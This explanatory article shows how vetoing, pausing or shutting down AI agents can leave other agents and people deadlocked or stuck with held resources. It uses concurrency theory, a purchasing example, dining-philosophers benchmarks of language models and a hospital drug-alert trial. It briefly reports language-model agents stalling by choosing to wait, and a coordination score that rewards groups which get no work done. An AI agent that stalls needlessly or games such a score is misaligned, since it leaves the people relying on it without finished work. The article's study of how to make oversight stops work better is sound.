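# When blocking an AI agent causes harm: deadlock, held resources and half-finished work

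## How stopping one agent can leave others stuck

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, changing records, spending money or steering a machine. People and automatic checks often have to stop agents because an action looks wrong or because nobody is sure yet that it is right. An intervention is any outside act that keeps an agent from continuing as it would have. It can be a veto, which refuses one proposed action while the agent keeps running; a pause, which suspends the agent with the intention of resuming it; or a shutdown, which ends its run.

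Stopping an agent can cause trouble even when the stop works as designed, though much of the research on stopping agents is about whether a capable agent would resist. Agents share budgets, files, roads and warehouse aisles with other agents and with people, so stopping one may hold up the rest. Driverless taxis, for example, blocked traffic when they stopped in the streets of San Francisco. Computer scientists met the same problem half a century ago, when operating systems began to run many programs at once, and most of the terms they used also apply to agents.

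### A purchase that nobody can finish

Suppose a company uses two software agents to buy and deliver equipment. The purchasing agent has reserved the project's budget and ordered 200 heaters from a supplier. Before it pays, a finance reviewer notices that the order is unusually large and pauses the agent. The reviewer needs to know the delivery cost before making a decision, and that figure comes from the shipping agent. The shipping agent can get a firm price only by booking a carrier, which requires a deposit from the same project budget. But the budget system accepts only one reservation per project at a time, and the paused purchasing agent still holds it.

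The reviewer waits for the shipping agent, which waits for the purchasing agent, which waits for the reviewer, even though none of them has made an obvious mistake.

The pause causes three kinds of harm. The shipping agent has become a dependent, meaning an agent, machine or person that cannot finish until the stopped agent acts or gives something up. The reservation prevents everyone else from using the budget, including agents that have nothing to do with heaters and have not asked for money yet. The purchase is also half done, because the supplier has an order but no payment, and may start production or cancel during the review. Each harm needs its own repair. If the company gives the shipping agent a separate budget, that agent can stop waiting, but the supplier is still unpaid, and even if someone then pays the supplier by hand, the original budget stays reserved.

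A stall is any state in which work has stopped. Most stalls end when somebody acts. If the reviewer had been able to decide from the papers already on the desk, the shipping agent would only have been delayed. A deadlock is a stall in which each member of a group waits for another member, so none of them can proceed without outside help. The reviewer, the shipping agent and the purchasing agent are in a deadlock. The supplier is affected but is not part of it, because nobody in the group is waiting for the supplier. The locked budget and the unpaid order are conditions that a stop leaves behind, and they can do damage even without a deadlock.

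The line between an ordinary stall and a deadlock is less sharp when one of those waiting is a person than when all of them are programs. If the reviewer would just like to see the report, the stall is ordinary, because the reviewer can decide without it. But if company rules forbid approval without the report, the deadlock is real, and only an outsider can break it, such as a manager with the power to cancel the reservation.

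### The four conditions of deadlock

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) sets out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. The purchasing example meets all four.

1. Mutual exclusion: tasks claim exclusive control of the resources they need. The budget system accepts only one reservation per project.
2. Hold and wait: tasks keep what they already have while they wait for more. The purchasing agent keeps the reservation while it waits for a decision.
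3. No preemption: nobody can take a resource away before its holder has finished with it. The budget system has no command for cancelling another agent's reservation.
4. Circular wait: there is a closed chain in which each task holds something that the next one is requesting.

A report or a decision can be treated as a "resource" that someone "holds". Coffman and colleagues counted people and input information among the resources of a production process. In their opening example, one program waits for a disk while the program that controls the disk waits for the first to finish updating a file. Later writers often treat waiting for information as a separate problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes resource deadlocks from communication deadlocks, which come from a failure in the flow of information, as when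 a warehouse worker waits for instructions that never arrive. The purchasing example mixes the two kinds, which makes the deadlock hard to spot because the budget system's records show only one of the three waits. Of the other two, one appears only in a message queue and the other is known only to the reviewer.

When there is only one unit of each resource and the first three conditions hold, a closed circle is both necessary and sufficient for deadlock. When there are several interchangeable units, a circle makes deadlock possible but not certain. For example, if the project had two budget lines and an agent outside the circle was about to release the other one, the shipping agent could take that and carry on. Deadlock can also become certain before any agent is waiting. Coffman and colleagues plotted the progress of two tasks against each other and marked a region of the diagram where neither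 task is waiting yet but deadlock is already certain. Similarly, the shipping agent might spend all morning on other deliveries before it asks for the budget. Nothing looks wrong until then, but given the reviewer's rule, deadlock became certain when the pause began.

Before the pause, the reviewer's other work might have depended on the shipping report, and the shipping agent depended on the purchasing agent, but the purchasing agent depended on nobody. It could pay and release the budget, after which the carrier would get its deposit and the report would go out. The pause made the purchasing agent wait for the reviewer, which created the circular wait. It also meant that the purchasing agent, which had only been holding a resource, was now holding it while waiting. A pause can also create the third condition, no preemption. Many agents will voluntarily give a resource back if another agent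 asks for it, but a suspended agent does not answer requests. Mutual exclusion is the only one of the four conditions that a pause cannot create, because it is a property of the resource.

Agents built on language models can deadlock without outside intervention. *DPBench* (2026) tested six models on a classic puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table, each needs two forks to eat, and neighbours share a fork. If everyone picks up one fork at the same moment, everyone waits forever. Four of the models produced no deadlocks when the philosophers acted one at a time, but ran into trouble when they acted simultaneously. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model and the one that failed most often, the failure rate fell to within the margin of error of zero with favourable settings for rounds of communication before the agents commit themselves, the coordination strategy in the prompt, and the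 size of the group. This suggests that the setup the agents work in is a large part of the cause, and a badly placed pause changes that setup.

Livelock and starvation, two problems related to deadlock, can also keep work from getting done. In a livelock, agents keep reacting to each other but make no progress. In Müller's example, two storage machines head for the same shelf, each backs away to let the other pass, and they repeat this indefinitely. A monitor that only checks whether agents are active won't detect this. In starvation, the system as a whole makes progress, but one member never gets its turn. If the reviewer always takes urgent cases first and urgent cases keep arriving, the heater order can stay paused forever, even though the reviewer never stops working and no agents are waiting on each other in a circle.

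### Why a refusal looks safe

A good stop has to satisfy both safety and liveness, a distinction Lamport (1977) drew for concurrent programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Safety properties state that something will not happen, and liveness properties state that something must happen. They are usually summarised as "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens". *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) uses traffic lights as an example. Safety requires that the north-south and east-west lights are never both green, and liveness requires that a red light eventually turns green. If every light stayed red, the junction would meet the safety requirement, but no traffic could cross.

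Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the distinction between safety and liveness precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an endless sequence of states (a program that ends simply repeats its last state). If an execution breaks a safety property, some finite opening stretch already contains a violation that no continuation can repair. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch, because some continuation would satisfy it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the company requires that its purchasing system send no payment without approval, which is a safety property, and that every order eventually be paid or cancelled, which is a liveness property.

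Refusing actions helps prevent harmful ones but can also stop necessary work from getting done. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, an online tutorial, notes that a program in which no process ever uses a resource trivially satisfies a rule against two processes using it at once. Similarly, a reviewer can prevent all unapproved payments by refusing every payment, including legitimate ones.

A gate is a check that sees each proposed action before it happens and allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. The same limit applies if the program is told that a step has been refused and can try another. Schneider gives the example of a seller whom a customer has paid. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything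 except deliver, but it cannot make the delivery happen, because the seller may stop. Similarly, a gate can block everything the purchasing agent tries to do except pay its supplier, and the supplier may still never be paid.

Setting a deadline turns the liveness property "the shipping agent gets the budget eventually" into the safety property "the shipping agent gets the budget within an hour", so anyone can detect a failure once the hour has passed. But a gate that can only refuse can't enforce the deadline because, as Schneider points out, halting a program does not halt the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program so that it takes no more steps, though this defeats the rule's purpose. A mechanism that can also insert its own actions, such as releasing the reservation, can enforce more than safety properties, but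 someone has to build that ability in addition to the power to block.

One of Schneider's corollaries is that ruling out more executions of a monitored program never breaks a safety property of that program. A builder could be misled into applying this to a group of agents, where stopping one agent may put the group into a state it would otherwise never have reached, such as the closed circle in the purchasing example. Deadlock freedom is itself a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's classification, because a deadlock is a bad event that happens at a definite point. A refusal that is harmless for the agent can therefore violate both safety and liveness properties of the group. Lamport notes in his tutorial that "deadlock freedom" is also the usual name for a liveness property that rules out livelock too, so anyone offered a "deadlock-free" product should ask which is meant. Starvation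 freedom is a liveness property under either usage, and no finite log is enough to prove that a waiting agent will never get its turn.

Current engineering for stopping language-model agents concentrates on safety guarantees. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives one of the most precise statements of these: nothing that needs approval happens between the pause and the decision, a rejected action never happens, resuming does not repeat an action, and nothing further happens once the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout. Khan deliberately leaves out the liveness guarantee, that every action on hold eventually gets a decision. That is a reasonable limit for a paper on enforcement, but a company that implemented all four guarantees perfectly could still leave the reviewer, the two agents and the heaters as they are.

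### What each kind of stop leaves behind

*Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for groups of language-model agents, separates an agent's local state, which only that agent can change directly, from the state of the environment, which other agents can also change. The purchasing agent's plan and its record of what it has done are local, and the reservation and the order are in the environment. An intervention acts on the agent and leaves the environment unchanged.

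| Intervention | What keeps running | What stays held | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The agent, without the refused action | Whatever the agent held, until it lets go | The agent cannot pay, but it can still cancel the order and release the budget |
| Pause | Everyone else, and sometimes other branches of the same agent | Everything, for as long as the pause lasts | The budget is locked and the supplier unpaid, but the agent's plan survives |
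| Shutdown | Everyone else, including helpers that the agent has already started | Anything without an automatic release | The budget is locked in the name of an agent that no longer runs, and its plan may be lost |

A veto harms an agent's dependents least, provided the agent still has something sensible to do. An agent that keeps proposing the same payment makes no more progress than a paused one. A shutdown may release less than a veto does, because it removes the only party with the information about what to release.

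Pausing an agent for approval also may not pause everything it is doing. Khan tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five can ask for approval before an action, and in all five a pause suspended only its own branch of the work, so an action running in parallel took effect while the human was still deciding. In the purchasing example, the payment would wait for the reviewer, but a message to the supplier sent in the same step would go out. With live models driving unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It is probably rarer in everyday use, since on a standard set of customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not appear. Cancelling was also incomplete, because a tool already running in the background could finish its work after the caller had seen the cancellation.

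Even a pause that stopped every action would leave the agent holding its resources. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, rates a response to a pause as safe if the agent does nothing except observe, hold or cancel pending operations, save a checkpoint, report its status and ask for permission to resume. This is a sensible test of obedience, but the list doesn't include releasing a reservation, unless that counts as a cancellation. An agent trained to pass such tests could therefore learn to keep holding the budget while paused.

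The difficulty with shutting down an agent is dealing with work it has already sent elsewhere. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated, and for safe ways to resume if the interruption proves unwarranted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further. Its definition of interruptibility makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, undoing its effects. In the example, that duty would fall on whoever runs the company's agent platform, and it would cover the order at the supplier.

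The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". An agent that others depend on is in a safe state if it can stay stopped without harming or obstructing others, and the paused purchasing agent is not in one. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects that such provisions rarely spell out what counts as safe. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate the interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

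## Finding out who depends on an agent before it can be stopped

Stopping an agent is safe only if nobody is left stuck waiting for it, so whoever builds the stop mechanism has to know who might be waiting. In the purchasing example, the reviewer paused the agent without knowing that the shipping agent needed the same budget. A builder can find most dependents in advance by listing what the agents share, diagramming who could wait for whom, and then checking, for each step of an agent's work, who would be stuck if it stopped there.

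### What to put on the list

The list should cover the agents, the people they deal with, the resources they share and the messages they wait for. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that designs coordination rules for groups of language-model agents, starting from a similar list that leaves out the people. The tool records a shared resource either as a lock, which one agent at a time can hold, or as a counter, which suits a pool such as a stock of eight biological samples. For each message channel, it records the sender, the receiver and the kinds of message the channel can carry. People need their own entries because a reviewer can both delay agents and wait for them.

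The easiest entries to miss are resources that nobody thinks of as locks. A reviewer's time is one, since every open question delays those behind it. An agent that stops halfway through a change to a code branch can leave the branch broken for everyone who builds on it. A service may limit how many connections an account can have open, and a paused agent may keep its connections open. A service may also limit requests per minute, and although that limit refills during the pause, waiting agents that keep retrying can use it up. Road space can be held too, as in Coffman and colleagues' drawing of a square of streets with a car blocking each corner. Each car occupies the space that the car behind it needs and cannot leave until the car ahead moves.

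Agents may share resources without knowing it. *ToolSched* (2026) describes agents that run on one computer in separate containers, which are lightweight walls between programs. By default, an agent has no information about agents in other containers, yet they all draw on the same machine, and a command may fail because the machine has run short of resources. A plan of the dependencies between steps won't reveal this. *PeakBench* (2026) points out that such a plan shows which steps may run in parallel, but not whether the infrastructure can handle them all at once.

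Agents may also hold an ordinary lock for much longer than its designer expects. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which agents claimed tasks through a shared file with a lock on it. Some agents held the lock too long, some never released it, and some failed while holding it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three would have. Cursor also gave one agent the job of checking everyone's work and resolving conflicts, but dropped the role because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. Lin gives no counts of these failures, but they suggest that a builder listing what agents depend on should include roles as well as files.

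In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such locks lead to deadlock. Database programs usually hold locks for milliseconds, but an agent can hold them for minutes while its language model works out the next step. The researchers tested a standard method in which each agent keeps all its locks until it finishes. On ten workloads with heavy competition for shared data, this method produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have running one after another.

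Lyu and colleagues also recorded a dependence that involved no lock. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of some software, while another was preparing a trial release by copying the settings of one of those services. The second agent copied the settings before the first had repaired them, so the trial release contained the fault, and both agents reported success. Pausing the repairing agent would give others more time to copy faulty settings, so the list should include what each agent reads as well as what it changes.

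No list made in advance will be complete. As Lyu and colleagues note, agents often plan as they go, so nobody can say beforehand what they will change. The builder has to correct the list from logs of what the agents used.

### Drawing the wait-for graph

A wait-for graph has an arrow from each party to every party it is waiting for. While a system is running, software can search the graph for circles. At design time, the builder draws the waits that could happen, such as an arrow from the shipping agent to the purchasing agent if the shipping agent needs a budget that the purchasing agent may be holding. A paused agent also needs an arrow to whoever can resume it. This arrow is easy to forget because it exists only during an intervention, but it completes the circle in the purchasing example.

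The builder can find an agent's dependents by following the arrows backwards from it, first to everyone who waits for it, then to everyone who waits for them. Stopping an agent can strand people even if the arrows don't form a circle. The builder also has to mark whether a party needs everything it is waiting for or just one of those things. For example, if one of two managers is away, an agent that needs approval from both is stuck, but an agent that needs only one approval can still get it from the other manager.

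The answer changes as the agent works, so the builder has to repeat the exercise for each step. The answers for the purchasing agent are as follows.

| The agent stops just after it has | It still holds | Who is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Compared suppliers | Nothing | Nobody |
| Reserved the budget | The budget | The shipping agent and anyone else who needs the budget |
| Ordered the heaters | The budget | The same, and the supplier, who is waiting for payment |
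| Paid the supplier | The budget | The shipping agent and anyone else who needs the budget |
| Released the budget | Nothing | Nobody |

If the reviewer can't decide without the shipping report, the reviewer is also stuck in every case where the shipping agent is. The table also shows that checking the purchase before the agent reserves the budget would leave nobody stuck, as long as the agent has chosen what to buy by then.

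Waits for messages are harder to get right than waits for locks. In one task set by Xia and colleagues, seven agents write a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. In the first design, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then ended its run. But the reviewer could send a researcher's section back for revision, and the researcher would then ask for new figures from an analyst that was no longer running. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. Shutting the analyst down from outside at the same moment would strand the same three agents.

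Xia and colleagues found this fault with a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of the agents' steps, within set limits. The failing sequence was 97 steps long, so a person with a diagram would probably have missed it. They used a language model to write designs for 48 tasks. Thirty designs passed the checker at the first attempt, including all nine for tasks that involved only locks, and the other eighteen passed after one to four repairs. The failures came from messages combined with retries, choices or multi-step exchanges, so it makes sense for a builder with limited time to start with the arrows that stand for messages.

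The same method could cover interventions. Xia and colleagues' notation lets a designer give an agent a choice between two branches, and the checker explores both. A builder could add a "stop here" branch at every step where a person or gate might pause the agent, and the checker would then search for sequences that leave the others stuck. Xia and colleagues did not try this, but they did run agents on tasks with added faults. Across 270 runs on 15 tasks, 31.1% of the runs with unchecked designs ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 14.1% of those with checked designs, and the difference was largest in runs with faults. Some failures remained partly because agents can depart from the order of steps in the design. The checker also checked only for deadlock, not for livelock or starvation.

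### The banker's algorithm

Arrows are less useful when agents draw on a pool of identical units, such as slots on a server, because an agent that needs three more units is not waiting for any particular holder. Edsger Dijkstra's banker's algorithm handles this case by arithmetic. In the version that Dijkstra (1982), in *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm*, sets out, a banker lends units to processes and knows four things:

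- the loan of each process, which is the number of units it holds now
- its need, which is the most it will ever hold at once
- its claim, which is its need minus its loan, and so the most it may still ask for before giving anything back
- the cash, which is the number of units that nobody holds

A pattern of loans is safe if the banker can grant requests in a way that guarantees every process its units within a finite time. This kind of safety is a property of the whole group, unlike the safe state of a single stopped agent. The banker grants a request only if the resulting pattern would still be safe. Otherwise, the request waits.

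The check looks for any process whose claim is no larger than the cash. That process could borrow all it needs, finish and return its whole loan, so the banker adds the loan to the cash and looks for another. If every process can finish in this way, the pattern is safe. The banker can pick among the processes that could finish in any order, because the cash only grows, and a process that could finish now could also finish later. Dijkstra proved that one failed attempt is therefore enough to show that a pattern is unsafe. According to NYU's lecture notes *Operating Systems* (2008), finding one process that can finish is not enough to show that a pattern is safe, and an unsafe pattern may not end in deadlock, since processes may ask for less than their maximum.

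Suppose three agents share ten units, of which two are free.

| Agent | Holds | May need in total | May still ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The pattern is safe when all the agents are running. A can take the two free units, finish and return six. B can then take five of those, finish and leave eight free, which is more than enough for C.

Dijkstra's guarantee depends on every process eventually finishing and returning the units it borrowed. A paused agent does neither, so we can test a pause by leaving that agent's units out of the pool and checking whether the others can still finish. Pausing C blocks no other agent, because A can finish and leave six units free, and B needs at most five. Pausing B blocks no other agent, because A and C can each finish with the two units that are free. Pausing A could block B, because only C can finish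 with those two units. That leaves four units free, and B will be stuck if it needs all five.

The result also depends on when A is paused. If A takes a fifth unit, one is left, and the pattern is still safe because A needs only one more. Pausing A at that point would prevent both B and C from finishing. If A instead returned one of its four units just before the pause, C could finish, leaving five units free, and then B could finish.

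Having the banker refuse every loan that would make some later pause harmful can stall all the agents. Suppose A holds three units instead of four, so that three are free. Pausing any one agent would now be harmless. But if A takes another unit, pausing A would strand B, and if B or C takes one, pausing C would strand both A and B. The banker would therefore refuse all three requests, and the agents would wait even though three units are free. The arithmetic is more useful to the person about to pause an agent, who can choose a better moment or ask the agent to return some units first.

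Few systems use the banker's algorithm as Dijkstra described it. A University of Virginia page on deadlock, whose writer knows of no use of the algorithm in modern software, describes fixed rules as far more common. One reason is that the algorithm requires each process's maximum resource need in advance. For agents that plan as they go, that maximum may be a guess. But where a platform already caps what each agent can spend or how many server slots it can take, the cap can be used as the maximum.

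### Fixed orders and broken symmetry

A fixed rule prevents deadlock by ensuring that at least one of the four conditions never holds. Coffman and colleagues describe three such rules, which they credit to Havender. The first requires agents to request everything they need at once and start only when they have it all. No agent then holds one resource while waiting for another, which removes the hold-and-wait condition. The second requires an agent to give back what it holds whenever the system refuses it something more, which removes the no-preemption condition. The third puts the resources in a fixed order and lets an agent request only those that come later than the ones it already has. This removes circular wait, because in a circle each agent would be waiting for a resource later in the order than the one it holds, so some resource would have to come later than itself, which is impossible.

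The dining philosophers puzzle, in which neighbours share forks, shows how a fixed order works. Dijkstra set the original version as an exam exercise in 1965. Suppose five philosophers share forks numbered 1 to 5, and each picks up the lower-numbered fork first. Four of them start on the same side, but the one between forks 5 and 1 starts on the other side, so they cannot form a circle in which each waits for the next.

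Another remedy is to break the symmetry, because the deadlock arises from everyone following the same rule at the same moment. One philosopher could start with the right fork while the rest start with the left, or odd-numbered and even-numbered philosophers could start on different sides. This also removes circular wait, since a full circle requires everyone to hold the fork on the same side. Waiting a random time before reaching for a fork breaks the symmetry too, but it only makes circular wait less likely.

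A fixed order works only if it includes everything that agents wait for. IBM's OS/360 operating system acquired storage, devices and data in a fixed order when it started a job, but Coffman and colleagues note that programs could still create a circular wait through a separate locking facility. In the purchasing example, a workable order is the reviewer's decision, then the shipping report, then the budget. The purchasing agent would have to get its decision before reserving the budget, and the shipping agent could use the budget while it prepared the report. An unexpected pause breaks this order because an agent that already holds the budget must then wait for a decision.

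A fixed order also doesn't limit the harm from a pause. Suppose someone pauses the fourth philosopher, who has just picked up forks 4 and 5. The third may be holding fork 3 and waiting for 4, the second holding 2 and waiting for 3, and the first holding 1 and waiting for 2, while the fifth waits for 1. All four are stuck, even though their arrows form a line with no circle. If the philosophers had to take both forks at once or neither, only the third and the fifth would be stuck, and the first and second could take turns. The give-back rule limits the harm in the same way, because those who are waiting hold nothing. Coffman and colleagues object to the all-at-once rule because resources may sit unused for long periods, but that may be acceptable where people often pause agents.

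### Language models at the table

*DPBench* turned the puzzle into a test for five language models and, for comparison, a program that made random legal moves. At each step, a philosopher could grab the left or right fork, put down its forks or wait. A philosopher with both forks at the end of a step ate and then released both. A game lasted up to 30 steps. The game counted as a deadlock if, at the end of any step, every fork was taken and nobody had two, or if the steps ran out before everyone had eaten enough. This is looser than the usual definition, because a philosopher could still have put a fork down. The table gives the results for five philosophers who received the standard instructions and could not send messages.

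| Player | Games in each mode | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% | 0% |

When everyone acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than the random program, though with so few games the difference between GPT-5.2 and random play could be chance. Random players avoid deadlock more easily because they rarely all make the same move. Random play was not better overall, since GPT-5.2 ate about 50% more meals per step.

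Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 also stalled when they took turns, mostly because they chose to wait. Claude waited on about 36% of its moves in the games it failed, while Gemini waited on about 11% in games it completed. In Claude's failed games, philosophers alternated between waiting and grabs that achieved nothing until time ran out. No philosopher ever held two forks or put one down. An agent told to wait whenever it is unsure could stall a real system in the same way.

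Three rounds of messages before each move cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate from 90% to zero in 20 games, while a single round left it at 86.7%. One round lets the philosophers announce their plans but gives them no chance to revise them after hearing the others. An ordering rule in the instructions also cut the rate to zero, as did advice to sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork. Under the rule, even-numbered philosophers were to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. This amounts to a fixed order, because the forks can be numbered so that everyone takes the lower number first. The ordering rule produced the most meals, at 0.73 per step, compared with 0.56 for three rounds of messages and 0.28 for the advice to wait. Giving the model a memory of the last few steps made no detectable difference, but doubling the group to ten philosophers reduced deadlock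 to 10%.

These remedies may not prevent every deadlock. Even with none in 20 games, the true rate could be as high as 16%, and *DPBench* tested both the multi-round messages and the changed instructions on only one model. A builder who can enforce an order in the lock software should do so rather than rely on the instructions, since a model may not follow them every time.

Newer models also deadlocked. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a follow-up to *DPBench*, reports results from 30 games of five rounds for each model. With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the philosophers took turns in a shuffled order, and all four models now have successors.

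The follow-up also shows that a score can reward a group that gets nothing done. The formula gave one point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, with small deductions for unequal shares and idle turns. Mistral-Small 24B, a smaller model, avoided deadlock in five games out of six and scored 0.83, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 0.87, even though no philosopher ate a meal. Hasan and BusiReddyGari recommend reporting meals and deadlocks separately, and a company testing its own agents should count finished work as well as stalls.

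Neither study tested outside interventions, such as pausing a philosopher who was holding a fork or refusing one of its moves. The results therefore show how often models get stuck on their own, but not how well a group copes when someone stops one of its members. A builder could test that by pausing one philosopher partway through a game and counting how many of the others still eat.

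## Deciding whether to block, and how strongly

Once a builder has worked out who depends on an agent, anyone about to stop it can compare the harm the stop would do with the harm it might prevent. In the purchasing example, the reviewer has to weigh the risk of paying for heaters the company doesn't need against the harm of delaying the shipping agent over an order that may be fine.

### Comparing the two harms

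The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is harmful
- *L*, the harm if a harmful action runs
- *S*, the harm that the stop itself does, mostly to dependents
- *V*, the value that the company loses if it blocks a harmless action

Letting the action run costs *pL* on average. Blocking it costs *S* whether or not the action was harmful, plus *V* if it was harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*. Blocking therefore pays if

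*pL* > *S* + (1 − *p*)*V*

Suppose the chance of harm is 2%, a harmful payment would cost $10,000, a harmless one is worth $20 to the company, and a stop costs each dependent $50. Letting the payment run costs $200 on average. With one dependent, blocking costs $50 plus 98% of $20, or $69.60, so the reviewer should block. Blocking is still cheaper with three dependents, at $169.60, but with four it costs $219.60, and letting the payment run is cheaper.

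Of a hundred such payments, two are harmful and would cost $20,000 in total. Blocking all hundred costs $6,960 if each block holds up one dependent and $26,960 if each holds up five. With one dependent, blocking them all is the right policy, even though 98 of the blocks stop harmless payments and the reviewer might look overcautious.

Rearranging the formula shows that blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above (*S* + *V*) / (*L* + *V*). This threshold is about 0.7% with one dependent and 2.7% with five. Few reviewers can tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance, so with five dependents the decision depends on a guess. The harm from the stop is easier to reduce, and it is also easier to estimate because the wait-for graph shows the dependents and the company can find out how much harm an hour's delay causes them.

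For that reason, the result for five dependents is a reason to consider a gentler stop before letting the payment run. For example, the reviewer could refuse the payment but let the agent hand back the budget, so that the shipping agent loses only a few minutes. However, the purchasing agent would still be running and might do the same damage another way. Suppose this gentler stop prevents only 60% of the expected harm but costs each dependent $10 instead of $50. The table shows how much each choice saves on average, compared with letting the payment run.

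| Choice | One dependent | Five dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Let the payment run | $0 | $0 |
| Full stop | $130.40 | −$69.60 |
| Gentler stop | $90.40 | $50.40 |

The full stop is best with one dependent. The gentler stop is best with five and remains worthwhile with up to ten. Letting the payment run is best only when every available stop would do more harm than it prevents.

The formula is simpler than most real decisions. The cost of a stop grows with its length, and a deadlock lasts until somebody breaks it, so the figure of $50 per dependent holds only if somebody notices. If a pause only delays a harmless purchase, *V* should be the cost of the delay, not the full value of the purchase. If the company can get its money back after a bad payment, *L* is smaller. An average is also a poor guide when the worst outcome is ruin or death, and a company may reasonably block such actions at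 a much lower chance of harm than the formula gives.

The two harms also tend to fall on different people. A reviewer who approves a bad payment will probably be held responsible, whereas the people held up by a stop may never learn why they are waiting. Reviewers who look after their own interests will therefore block too often, unless the company records the harm its stops cause. The same bias can affect whoever sets a gate's threshold, because reducing misses means accepting more false blocks.

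### The drug-alert trial

Some of the best evidence that a well-meant block can do harm comes from medicine. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, at two hospitals in Philadelphia, of software that refused clinicians' orders. The software followed a fixed rule, so the trial's figures don't carry over to AI agents. But the researchers looked for harm from the block as well as benefits, which few people who build such blocks do.

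The rule concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Normally a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered the two together, but some clinicians prescribed them anyway. On-screen warnings are often no more effective, because clinicians see so many that they tend to ignore them.

Penn Medicine, the organisation that includes the two hospitals, distinguishes a soft stop, which only issues a warning, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. The trial used a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician justified it in a deliberately inconvenient way. Clinicians could phone the pharmacy or enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the alert window for only seven alerts.

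The researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to the alert and 986 to the usual phone call. They counted the alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians held off for that long after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the other group would have seen one. After adjustment for differences between the clinicians, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

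Every month, the researchers also looked for patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted, and they found four in total. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, should have received the antibiotic as a precaution and did not. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early, after about six months. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from half the clinicians, because it was so sure the alert would work.

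The alerts in the trial concerned 52 patients, so the four disruptions amount to about one patient in thirteen. They occurred even though every clinician could override the block with a phone call, which suggests that builders shouldn't assume a block is harmless because it can be overridden.

The trial does not show that the alert did more harm than good. The researchers knew about the delays, but they had not counted how many cases of bleeding the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the harm or the benefit was greater, and that finding out would require further review of the records of patients who received both drugs. In terms of the formula, the board had some evidence about *S* and almost none about *pL*. Ending the trial may still have been reasonable, since the hospitals could rely on a gentler stop, the pharmacist's phone call. They kept using the calls afterwards,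 and according to Penn Medicine about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

Most computer alerts have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that reported on patients' health found a benefit. The reviewers mention the Philadelphia trial as an exception, along with a study in which infections after heart surgery rose after an alert was introduced to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. These exceptions don't justify giving up on blocking, but they are a reason to measure the harm a block causes.

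### The trading halts of August 2015

A stop can also affect people who have never dealt with the party that was stopped. On the morning of 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply, and automatic rules halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times. Many people traded exchange-traded funds that day, which hold a collection of shares and are bought and sold like shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because professional traders buy the fund when its price is below that value and sell it when the price is above it. White (2016), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, explained in the speech *Equity Market Structure in 2016 and for the Future* that traders can value a fund reliably only if the market in its holdings works smoothly.

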